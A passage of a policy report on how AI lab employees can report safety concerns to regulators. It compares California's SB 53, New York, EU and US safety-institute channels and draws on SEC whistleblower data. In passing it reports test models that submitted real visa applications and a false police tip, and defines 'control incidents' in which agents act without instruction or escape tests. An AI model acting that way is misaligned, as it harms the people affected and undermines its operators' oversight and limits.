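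Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets.

Gandhi's point about misuse has some support in theory, since a regulator can't easily tell a conscientious employee from one with a grudge. The point about trade secrets is weaker. It would be a good reason not to protect leaks to newspapers, but the amendments also removed protection from contractors who report to the Attorney General in confidence. Those reports are exempt from public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing them on.

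SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, and an employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. The Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it concluded that staff are protected only after harm has occurred, except where they accurately predict a catastrophe. The danger must still be very large, however. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

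Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a bold step to protect warnings about practices that may be legal. Such protection was new for AI, but the Public Press found that US laws on aviation, cars and railways already provided it and also covered contractors.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

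The RAISE Act leaves staff protection to New York's existing labour law, which protects lab staff better than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, and it protects people who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people, or any other minimum number. The public bodies that workers can inform include Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies. However, workers must try to tell their employer first unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger.

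Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general model as SB 53. Since 2025, the state's general whistleblower law has protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In both states, an ordinary engineer can warn the government about smaller dangers than California's catastrophic-risk rule covers. But most leading US labs are headquartered in or around San Francisco, so many of the people with the most to report depend on California's narrower law.

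### The European Union's channel

In November 2025, the European Commission opened a whistleblower tool for its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which makes them more useful to investigators than an anonymous source who sends a single letter.

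The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members, among others. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Someone who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office has the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority.

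The directive also protects some public disclosures. A worker is protected if she first reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback, which for national authorities is normally three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public straight away if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

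The AI Office also has stronger powers than any of the American offices that receive staff reports. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single SB 53 violation.

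The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the AI Office could intervene in a training run. A report must also concern a breach of the act rather than a general fear about where AI is heading.

The larger problem for staff is where they work. A researcher in Paris or Dublin can rely on the EU whistleblower directive. One in San Francisco can report through the EU tool, but if her American employer fired her for it, she would probably struggle to use European law against it. California's SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its recipients either. The EU channel has the strongest powers, but most lab staff who use it would therefore have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

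### The AI safety institutes

Unlike most regulators, the AI safety institutes have experts who test the newest models, so a researcher with a technical warning might reasonably want to take it to them.

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". CAISSI relies on the labs' cooperation for access to their models and has no general power to block a release or stop training.

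The independence of the US center for AI safety has become less certain. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

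Closer ties to the White House could get a whistleblower's report to someone powerful more quickly, but they could also make officials less willing to act on a report that embarrassed a company the administration favoured. The administration has strong tools even without a dedicated AI law, as its June order against Anthropic showed.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power over AI companies, so it depends on them to give it access to their models voluntarily. It can advise ministers and publish what it finds, but it can't order a company to hand over a model or stop training one.

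Neither the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) nor the UK's AI Security Institute has a publicly known procedure for taking reports from lab staff, though the law might still protect an employee who wrote to one. CAISI is part of a federal department, so it probably counts as a "federal authority" under California's SB 53. UK law protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, and the conditions are easiest to meet when they report to their employer or to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons". The UK institute was not on that list in 2025, so a researcher at a London lab who reported to it would have had to meet stricter conditions, similar to those for going to the press.

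An official contact at each institute would be a fairly cheap improvement. Staff could give their evidence to people able to judge it, and the institute could check a claim in its next round of testing without revealing that anyone had reported. The institute would still need to persuade another authority to act.

### The federal incident process

The US government began building an incident reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Another of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House's Super Intelligence Force declared on 9 October, the day Anthropic contacted it, that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models".

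The task force said this was "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that its statement did not explain how the government would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be. The statement also cited no statute. It was addressed to companies and did not mention reports from employees.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the following week that the task force had adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new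 laws or rules at its first official meeting.

Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and so compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses but excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent.

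This definition covers many events that SB 53 doesn't cover. For example, an agent that escapes a test and is caught within minutes could be a control incident even if nobody is injured. But the federal guidance is voluntary, while SB 53 is binding. SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with its own reporting rules, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and the document is intended to deal with catastrophic risk. The federal document doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could receive less information.

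By November the task force appears to have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, though the article comes from a software company and is not a first-hand account. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can help prevent the next accident but can also help someone suing the company.

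*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-November that the task force was also discussing how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. The US law behind existing cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December.

The government may still use pressure. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that don't cooperate, so the federal process could have considerable power even without a new statute. But the system as described relies on companies to report themselves and has no channel for lab staff. An employee who knows that her company has hidden an incident would need to find a willing federal official on her own.

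### Bills that would protect staff or strengthen regulators

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff the same basic protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it does not appear to have become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

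The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities or Congress about violations of federal law connected with AI. It would also cover reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department took too long. People who report financial misconduct are already better protected, since the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids obstructing reports to the SEC.

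This would fill several gaps in SB 53, particularly for contractors and for staff who want to talk to Congress, and would probably lead more people to report. But it would not give the officials who receive their reports any new power over a training run.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, though most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

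Evaluators inside the labs would ask questions every day, so they could also help conceal confidential reports, as routine inspections do.

California is considering similar powers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from 18 November for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably have to decide. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that those with an urgency clause need a two-thirds vote to pass.

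### Channels and their powers

The table compares the channels as they stood in early December 2026. The last column gives the highest rung on the ladder of state action that each recipient can clearly reach alone, using its powers over AI companies.

| Channel | Reports that the law protects | Who else may see a report | What the recipient can do | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Catastrophic dangers from covered employees; violations of law from any employee | Legislature, Governor, state agencies and federal government | Sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per violation | 5. Lawsuit or penalty |
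| Cal OES | Violations of law from any employee | The same officials | Review reports and pass them on | 1. Letter of inquiry |
| New York state authorities | Violations of law and substantial public dangers, from employees and contractors | Depends on the authority | Seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, from January 2027 | 5. Lawsuit or penalty |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act, from workers whom EU law covers | Officials handling the case | Demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and restrict sales | 5. Lawsuit or penalty, plus withdrawal from the EU market |
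| CAISSI | Probably the same as for the California Attorney General, if the employee works in California | Probably White House officials | Test models with the company's cooperation and alert the Commerce Department | 1. Letter of inquiry |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangers to health or safety, under stricter conditions than for a listed regulator | Other government officials | Test models with the company's cooperation and advise ministers | 1. Letter of inquiry |
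| White House incident process | No staff channel announced | Not yet settled | Press companies to report and fix incidents; other parts of government can impose export controls | 1. Letter of inquiry |

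## Statistics from whistleblowing in other industries

Statistics are needed to show how often agencies use their legal powers after a tip, but California's first official figures on reports from AI staff are not due until 2027. For now, the largest samples come from other industries, above all finance, where the SEC has run a whistleblower programme for more than a dozen years. Most of these samples cover only one route or include only successful cases, so they are weaker evidence for comparing the routes than their size suggests.

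### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected. If several people helped, they share it.

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 enforcement actions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, and everyone else sent about 15,000. That was an increase from about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, a figure from Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* that also excludes two prolific filers.

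| Fiscal year 2025 | All tips | Without the two prolific filers |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 27,000 | 15,000 |
| Tips per person who received an award | about 560 | about 310 |
| Tips per enforcement action with an award | about 870 | about 480 |

Awards vary a lot from year to year. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million over the full year (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). If the number of tips stayed at its 2025 level, the number of tips per award, excluding the two prolific filers, fell from about 310 to about 230, even if the quality of the tips did not improve.

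Whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the money they help the government collect, so the 2025 awards imply collections of roughly $200 million to $600 million, and the 2026 awards roughly $530 million to $1.6 billion. Some of that money came from penalties imposed in earlier years.

Civil penalties across the whole agency, by contrast, fell by about three quarters in a year. The SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2026, along with $752 million in repaid profits and interest (SEC, 2026). A year earlier, civil penalties were about $1.3 billion, excluding one huge fraud case and some money paid in other proceedings, according to Orrick (2026). They fell even though the SEC had received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in 2025. A few large cases can swing a year's total, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that totals are not the best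 measure of enforcement. Still, the drop suggests that an agency with clear powers and plenty of information can impose much smaller penalties from one year to the next.

### Why one award per 310 tips is not a tip's chance of success

The SEC makes an award only after an investigation, an enforcement action and a review of the claim. Most people who received awards in 2025 had therefore probably sent their tips in earlier years, when the number of tips was different, so 1 in 310 is not a tip's chance of success.

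Many useful tips also earn nothing. A tip that leads to a $900,000 penalty falls below the threshold for an award. The SEC also refuses awards to people who came forward only after investigators had asked them about the matter, or who didn't submit their information in the way the law requires. In 2025, one whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas, but received no payment because the government had not collected any money by the time of the final order.

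An investigation is government action even if it ends without a penalty. According to Orrick, the SEC closed 1,095 investigations in fiscal year 2025 without taking enforcement action. Outsiders can't tell how many of these began with a tip, but any tip that led to one would count as a success for this report, even though the award statistics would treat it as a failure.

Award counts can also overstate whistleblowers' effect, because some awards go to people who helped with an investigation that the SEC had already opened. In one 2025 case, several whistleblowers shared about $12 million for information that contributed to a wider investigation and more charges. The SEC might have acted without them, though probably on a smaller scale.

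Finally, the average success rate combines very different kinds of tips. Suppose that 500 of 15,000 tips come from employees with documents and the other 14,500 come from strangers with suspicions. If the SEC makes 50 awards and 40 go to the employees, their success rate is 8%, compared with about 0.07% for the strangers and 0.33% overall. A lab researcher with test results would be much more like the employees, so the overall rate probably understates her chance of success.

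The SEC has limited capacity, however. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, of which 113 followed from earlier convictions or court orders. Even if each of the other 235 had begun with a different tip, under 2% of 15,000 tips would have led to an action. Beri and Baker cite a complaint by Platt (2023) that only 30 to 50 employees review the SEC's whistleblower tips. With 27,000 tips a year, each employee would have to handle 540 to 900. Some true reports may therefore fail because nobody had time to pursue them.

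### What an insider adds to a case

Award statistics can't show whether an agency handles a case differently when an insider helps. To test this, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined a record of employees' allegations, obtained from the US government, with data on all enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation, such as false accounts.

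Cases with a whistleblower had higher monetary penalties for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Regulators also began enforcement proceedings sooner in these cases. For a warning about AI, the faster start matters more than the larger penalties.

SEC cases suggest why insiders might have this effect. The whistleblowers who shared about $12 million met enforcement staff many times, and the staff relied heavily on their leads. An employee who stays at the company can keep giving such help.

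Call and colleagues found an association, but this does not prove that whistleblowers caused the larger penalties. Serious frauds involve more people and do more damage, so they may attract both more whistleblowers and harsher punishment. A regulator might also act faster on a serious fraud even without a whistleblower's help.

Their sample also contains only cases in which the government took enforcement action, so it can't show how many whistleblowers a regulator ignored or whether a report made enforcement more likely. The results also don't separate employees who spoke to the press from those who didn't. They support the claim that inside information is valuable to a regulator that acts, but they don't show how to get a regulator to act.

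### Who brings fraud to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and tried to identify who first brought each one to light.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examines 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. The researchers selected them from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, dropping suits that courts had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million or that otherwise looked weak. They then searched news coverage of each case, finding about 800 articles on average. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board had revealed the fraud.

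| Who revealed the fraud | Share of these cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Shareholders, their lawyers and a few others account for the rest. Industry regulators and the SEC together revealed 20% of the frauds, compared with 13% for the media. But when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, the media's share rose to 24% and the SEC's fell to 6%. They attribute the media's larger share to journalists' incentives, since exposing a huge fraud at a famous company helps a reporter's career more than exposing a small one at an obscure company. A warning that a leading AI lab is risking a catastrophe would also be a big story, so the press might be more important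 for AI than the unweighted count suggests.

These figures record who exposed each scandal, whichever route the information took, so they do not compare the two routes. A case counts as exposed by an employee if the employee's role became known, whether they went to a regulator or a newspaper. If their role stayed secret, the case would probably count as the regulator's or journalist's discovery.

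The researchers tried to limit this problem by crediting the media only if a story cited no other source, even an anonymous one. They concede that they can't rule out secret tips, which would make employees look less important than they were. Some of the 13% and 7% that regulators appear to have discovered alone may therefore have come from confidential reports.

The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* because its reporting came first. Their method therefore leaves out people who give officials decisive evidence once a scandal is under way, even though those people can greatly affect what the government does.

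The outcome is different too, because the study measures whether a fraud came to light rather than whether a government acted. It misses frauds that nobody caught or that someone stopped before they became public.

### Money brings more employees forward

The clearest result about employees is that they revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues link the difference to rewards under the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the US government collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Health care employees can use the law more often because their companies receive a lot of public money. Employees in the sample whose claims succeeded collected $46.7 million on average.

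The researchers found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although their sample ended only two years later. If this holds for AI, laws that protect staff from retaliation may bring regulators fewer reports than laws that pay staff for reporting. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps a larger share than the SEC pays, because these whistleblowers may give up unusually lucrative careers.

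Percentage rewards would be small under California's current law. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. Under the SEC's rules, a whistleblower would get nothing from such a case, because sanctions must exceed $1 million. An AI reward programme would therefore need much larger penalties, or payments that don't depend on them.

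### Reporting inside or outside the organisation

*Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) examined 33 cases in which employers had wrongfully fired whistleblowers, comparing people who reported within their organisation with people who went outside it. Those who went outside tended to be more effective in changing the organisation's practices, but also suffered more extensive retaliation.

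The whistleblowers who went outside their organisation also had stronger evidence of wrongdoing and had worked there for less time. The stronger evidence could explain part of their success, because someone with damning documents has more reason to go outside and is more likely to be believed. Every whistleblower in the study had lost a job, so the sample excludes anyone who reported in confidence and kept theirs. The results also concern changes at the organisation, which can happen without any government action.

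The study offers some support for taking a serious concern outside the company. Its main limitation is that "external" covers both regulators and journalists, so it doesn't show which of them to tell.

Differences in legal protection make it hard to compare reports to the press with reports to regulators. *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why* explains that most of the early US federal laws protecting whistleblowers did not name a recipient, but implied that reports should go to the agency with power over the problem. People who went to the press could therefore be less sure of protection, and those who took that risk may have had better evidence or may have already tried other routes without success. If press reports succeed more often than reports to agencies, the reason could be who chose the press rather than what the press did.

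### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker followed their 30 cases from the first report to the last, which helps show how people move between recipients. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower support group. They span 15 industries, and 43% involve government bodies rather than companies. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews, news articles and academic work. Many of the percentages are ranges because some facts were unclear from the sources.

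The share of whistleblowers who reported outside their organisation rose from half at the first report to over 80% at the last. Beri and Baker point out that Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients with each attempt, in research that was not biased towards famous cases.

This movement shows that the mixed route is a normal way for a concern to develop, since many people try someone else when their first report fails. It does not prove that outside recipients get better results. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to report again, and probably never appears on a list of notable whistleblowers. People also tend to stop reporting once something works, so the successful report is usually the last one, whoever receives it.

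Most of the insiders reported while they still worked for the organisation, so public resignations such as Jacob Coxon's are not typical of this sample. Evidence about employees who stayed may not apply well to researchers who leave before reporting.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity. Three gave their material to journalists and the fourth, Chelsea Manning, gave it to WikiLeaks. None of the four cases involved a confidential report to a regulator. Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, later lost their anonymity. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 13% figure about confidential reporting, where an official may know an employee's name while the public does not.

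Fame probably lowers the figure too, since a named person makes a better news story. Beri and Baker think fame and psychological stress best explain the figure. In the fraud sample, which was not a list of famous people, employees did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases they revealed.

Retaliation was common in both samples. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped the careers of 17% to 30%. Among the named employees in the fraud sample, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These figures may overstate the risk of reporting confidentially, because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify, and people who suffer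 retaliation have more reason to go public.

### Samples that contain only successes

Beri and Baker warn that their sample includes only people whose reports had some effect on the wrongdoing. They wanted to include reports that failed and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but these cases often stay private. The sample is also biased towards famous cases, which affects confidential reporting and public disclosure differently.

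Suppose 100 employees report to a regulator and ten succeed, while 20 go to the press and five succeed. The press has the higher success rate, 25% against 10%. But a list of successes would contain ten reports to regulators and only five to the press, so a reader might think regulators work better.

If the list included only famous cases, it would contain all five press successes but only two of the ten regulator successes, because the other eight stayed confidential. The press would then appear to do better, by five cases to two. This would be true even if only 20 employees had reported to the regulator, which would give that route a success rate of 50%. Nobody can tell from such a list which route is more likely to succeed without knowing how many people tried each one and failed.

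Thirty cases is also a small sample, so these percentages are imprecise even as estimates for the famous whistleblowers on the two lists. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 31% for the 13% who sought anonymity, and roughly 31% to 69% for the half who first reported outside. A larger sample from the same lists would narrow these ranges but still contain only famous successes.

The SEC's totals avoid part of this problem because they include tips that failed, but they don't show what each tip led to. A more useful dataset would record every report an agency received in a year, whether the person who made it had inside evidence, whether she also went public, and what the agency had done about it a few years later. Agencies could publish this in aggregate without naming anyone. California's annual reports under SB 53 could eventually provide this data for AI, if officials chose to include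 outcomes.

### From fraud to AI

Fraud has a settled legal definition, and the SEC can investigate it, demand documents and seek penalties. But much of what worries AI researchers doesn't break any law, so the SEC's figures are most relevant to AI when the concern is about securities law, for example if a lab lies to investors about its safety tests. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements was also within the SEC's authority.

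The closest comparison to a warning about a lawful training run would be a true report to the SEC about something securities law doesn't cover. The SEC whistleblower programme's published totals do not show how often such reports lead to no action.

Employees may matter more in AI than in the fraud sample, where they revealed 17% of cases. Short sellers and analysts can find signs of fraud in a company's accounts, but they can't find the dangerous abilities of a model the company has never released. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud, although the effect disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight. Outsiders may have no substitute for that access at an AI lab, even when the danger is very large.

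Agencies also have much less time to act on reports from AI labs. In the 19 of Beri and Baker's cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, so an agency that took a year to act could still have stopped it. A training run may be over within a year. An insider's help in speeding up proceedings would be valuable only if the agency had already decided to take up the case.

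On the other hand, a regulator for frontier AI would oversee only a few companies and would probably receive far fewer than 27,000 tips a year, so it could examine each one more carefully than the SEC can. But Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which makes reporting socially riskier.

Safety violations are a closer match for AI risk than fraud is, because a warning can come before anyone is hurt. They made up only six cases (20%) in Beri and Baker's sample. Larger samples from aviation or nuclear power would be a better guide to what a confidential warning could achieve if an AI regulator could stop a training run, because regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor.

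## Cases that began with a regulator

Few people at AI companies are known to have taken a concern to a public authority before going to the press. All the known cases eventually became public, so they can't show how often confidential reports succeed. They are still useful because their dates often show which officials acted and what those officials had read beforehand.

The best documented AI case is the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures about Facebook, a social media case, are the fullest example of combining confidential reporting with public disclosure.

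### Why OpenAI staff turned to a securities rule

In May 2024, as several safety researchers were resigning from OpenAI, Vox reported that the company could take back vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he "did not know this was happening", according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). OpenAI then removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

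The press had therefore exposed the best-known clause, and the company had begun to fix it, before the whistleblowers filed their formal complaint with the SEC in June. Their complaint also covered other clauses. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm that represented them, lists four alleged violations:

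- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The complaint relied mainly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). The rule forbids actions that impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities law violation, such as threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It is not limited to employers, but only the SEC can bring a case under it, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections*. An OpenAI employee could not have sued under the rule if the SEC did nothing. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, but the rule also applies to privately held companies, according to Whistleblower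 Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

In 2024 no federal law specifically protected AI lab staff who reported dangerous AI, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not yet been introduced in Congress. Although the SEC is a financial regulator, it already had a confidential reporting process, accepted anonymous complaints and paid rewards. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, recommended an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as the safest way to report an AI safety concern.

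The securities rule also made the case much easier to prove. Officials mostly had to read some contracts, which the whistleblowers had attached, whereas a warning about a dangerous model would have required them to judge the model. The complaint reached an agency that had a clear remit and could verify the evidence, so the main uncertainty in the four steps from a warning to state action was whether officials were willing to act.

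Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. If the SEC had made OpenAI rewrite its agreements, an employee could have told the SEC that the company was misleading investors about its safety tests, but the rule would not have protected her if she had told the Commerce Department about a dangerous but lawful training run.

Kohn tried to address this gap in a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, arguing that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to use their existing powers against AI risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Kohn could rely on this argument for only about six months.

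### From the filing to the senators' letters

In a letter to Gensler dated 1 July 2024 and marked "strictly confidential", Kohn asked the SEC's commissioners to approve an investigation immediately. Kohn also asked the agency to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and current employees that they have a right to report to the SEC.

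The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post, the first newspaper to publish the story, disclosed in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) that it also got its copy from Grassley's office. One of the whistleblowers spoke to the Post anonymously.

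The whistleblowers had therefore reported privately to both a regulator and a legislator, and the legislator's office made the concern public. Their law firm accurately called the publication a leak, but the word could suggest that someone at the SEC was responsible.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Vox reports on the exit agreements, and OpenAI starts to change them |
| June | Whistleblowers file their complaint with the SEC |
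| 1 July | Kohn writes to Gensler |
| 13 July | The Washington Post reveals the complaint and the letter |
| 19 July | Grassley's staff speak to OpenAI and request records |
| 22 July | Five other senators write to Altman |
| 29 July | Grassley's staff speak to OpenAI again |
| 1 August | Grassley writes to Altman |

### The SEC never announced any action

Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. The agency has not announced any enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements.

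That silence does not rule out an investigation. The SEC can close a case without telling the public if it finds too little evidence or loses interest. Contact between the agency and OpenAI that summer would also be weak evidence of a new investigation, because the Wall Street Journal had reported in February 2024 that the SEC was already examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors around the time of Altman's brief removal in November 2023.

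The SEC publishes its orders under Rule 21F-17, so a penalty would be harder to miss. On 9 September 2024, ten weeks after Kohn's letter, it announced settlements with seven companies, some of whose agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards. National Law Review puts their combined penalties at $3 million. OpenAI was not one of the seven. The SEC's next chair, Paul Atkins, brought his first case under the rule on 22 May 2026, when the agency penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026).

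OpenAI's reforms in May 2024 would not have protected it from a penalty. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explain that Foot Locker had removed the offending clause before the SEC contacted it, and that the SEC did not have to prove the clause had deterred anyone. Foot Locker still paid $148,000. Kohn made the same point in the letter with an older case. The SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix its agreements.

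More likely, the SEC was unwilling to act. Gensler, who had brought many cases under the rule, left in January 2025, and the first under Atkins came 16 months later. Regulatory Oversight nevertheless sees the Foot Locker case as a sign of continuity between the two chairs. The change of chair can't be the whole explanation, because Gensler's SEC had more than six months to act on the OpenAI complaint and announced nothing.

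A fine would not have hurt OpenAI much. The seven companies paid an average of about $430,000. Even the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024, one of the largest penalties under the rule, would have been about 0.01% of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation that October. The notice to employees that Kohn requested would have been more valuable, because hundreds of people would have learned from it that they could safely talk to a regulator.

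### Separating the filing from the leak

The first formal letter came nine days after the Post's story. In U.S. Senate (2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman 12 questions and requested answers by 13 August. They gave "recent reports" as their reason and cited five news articles, only one of which was about the SEC complaint. The others covered the resignations, the June open letter, a hack of OpenAI and rushed safety tests.

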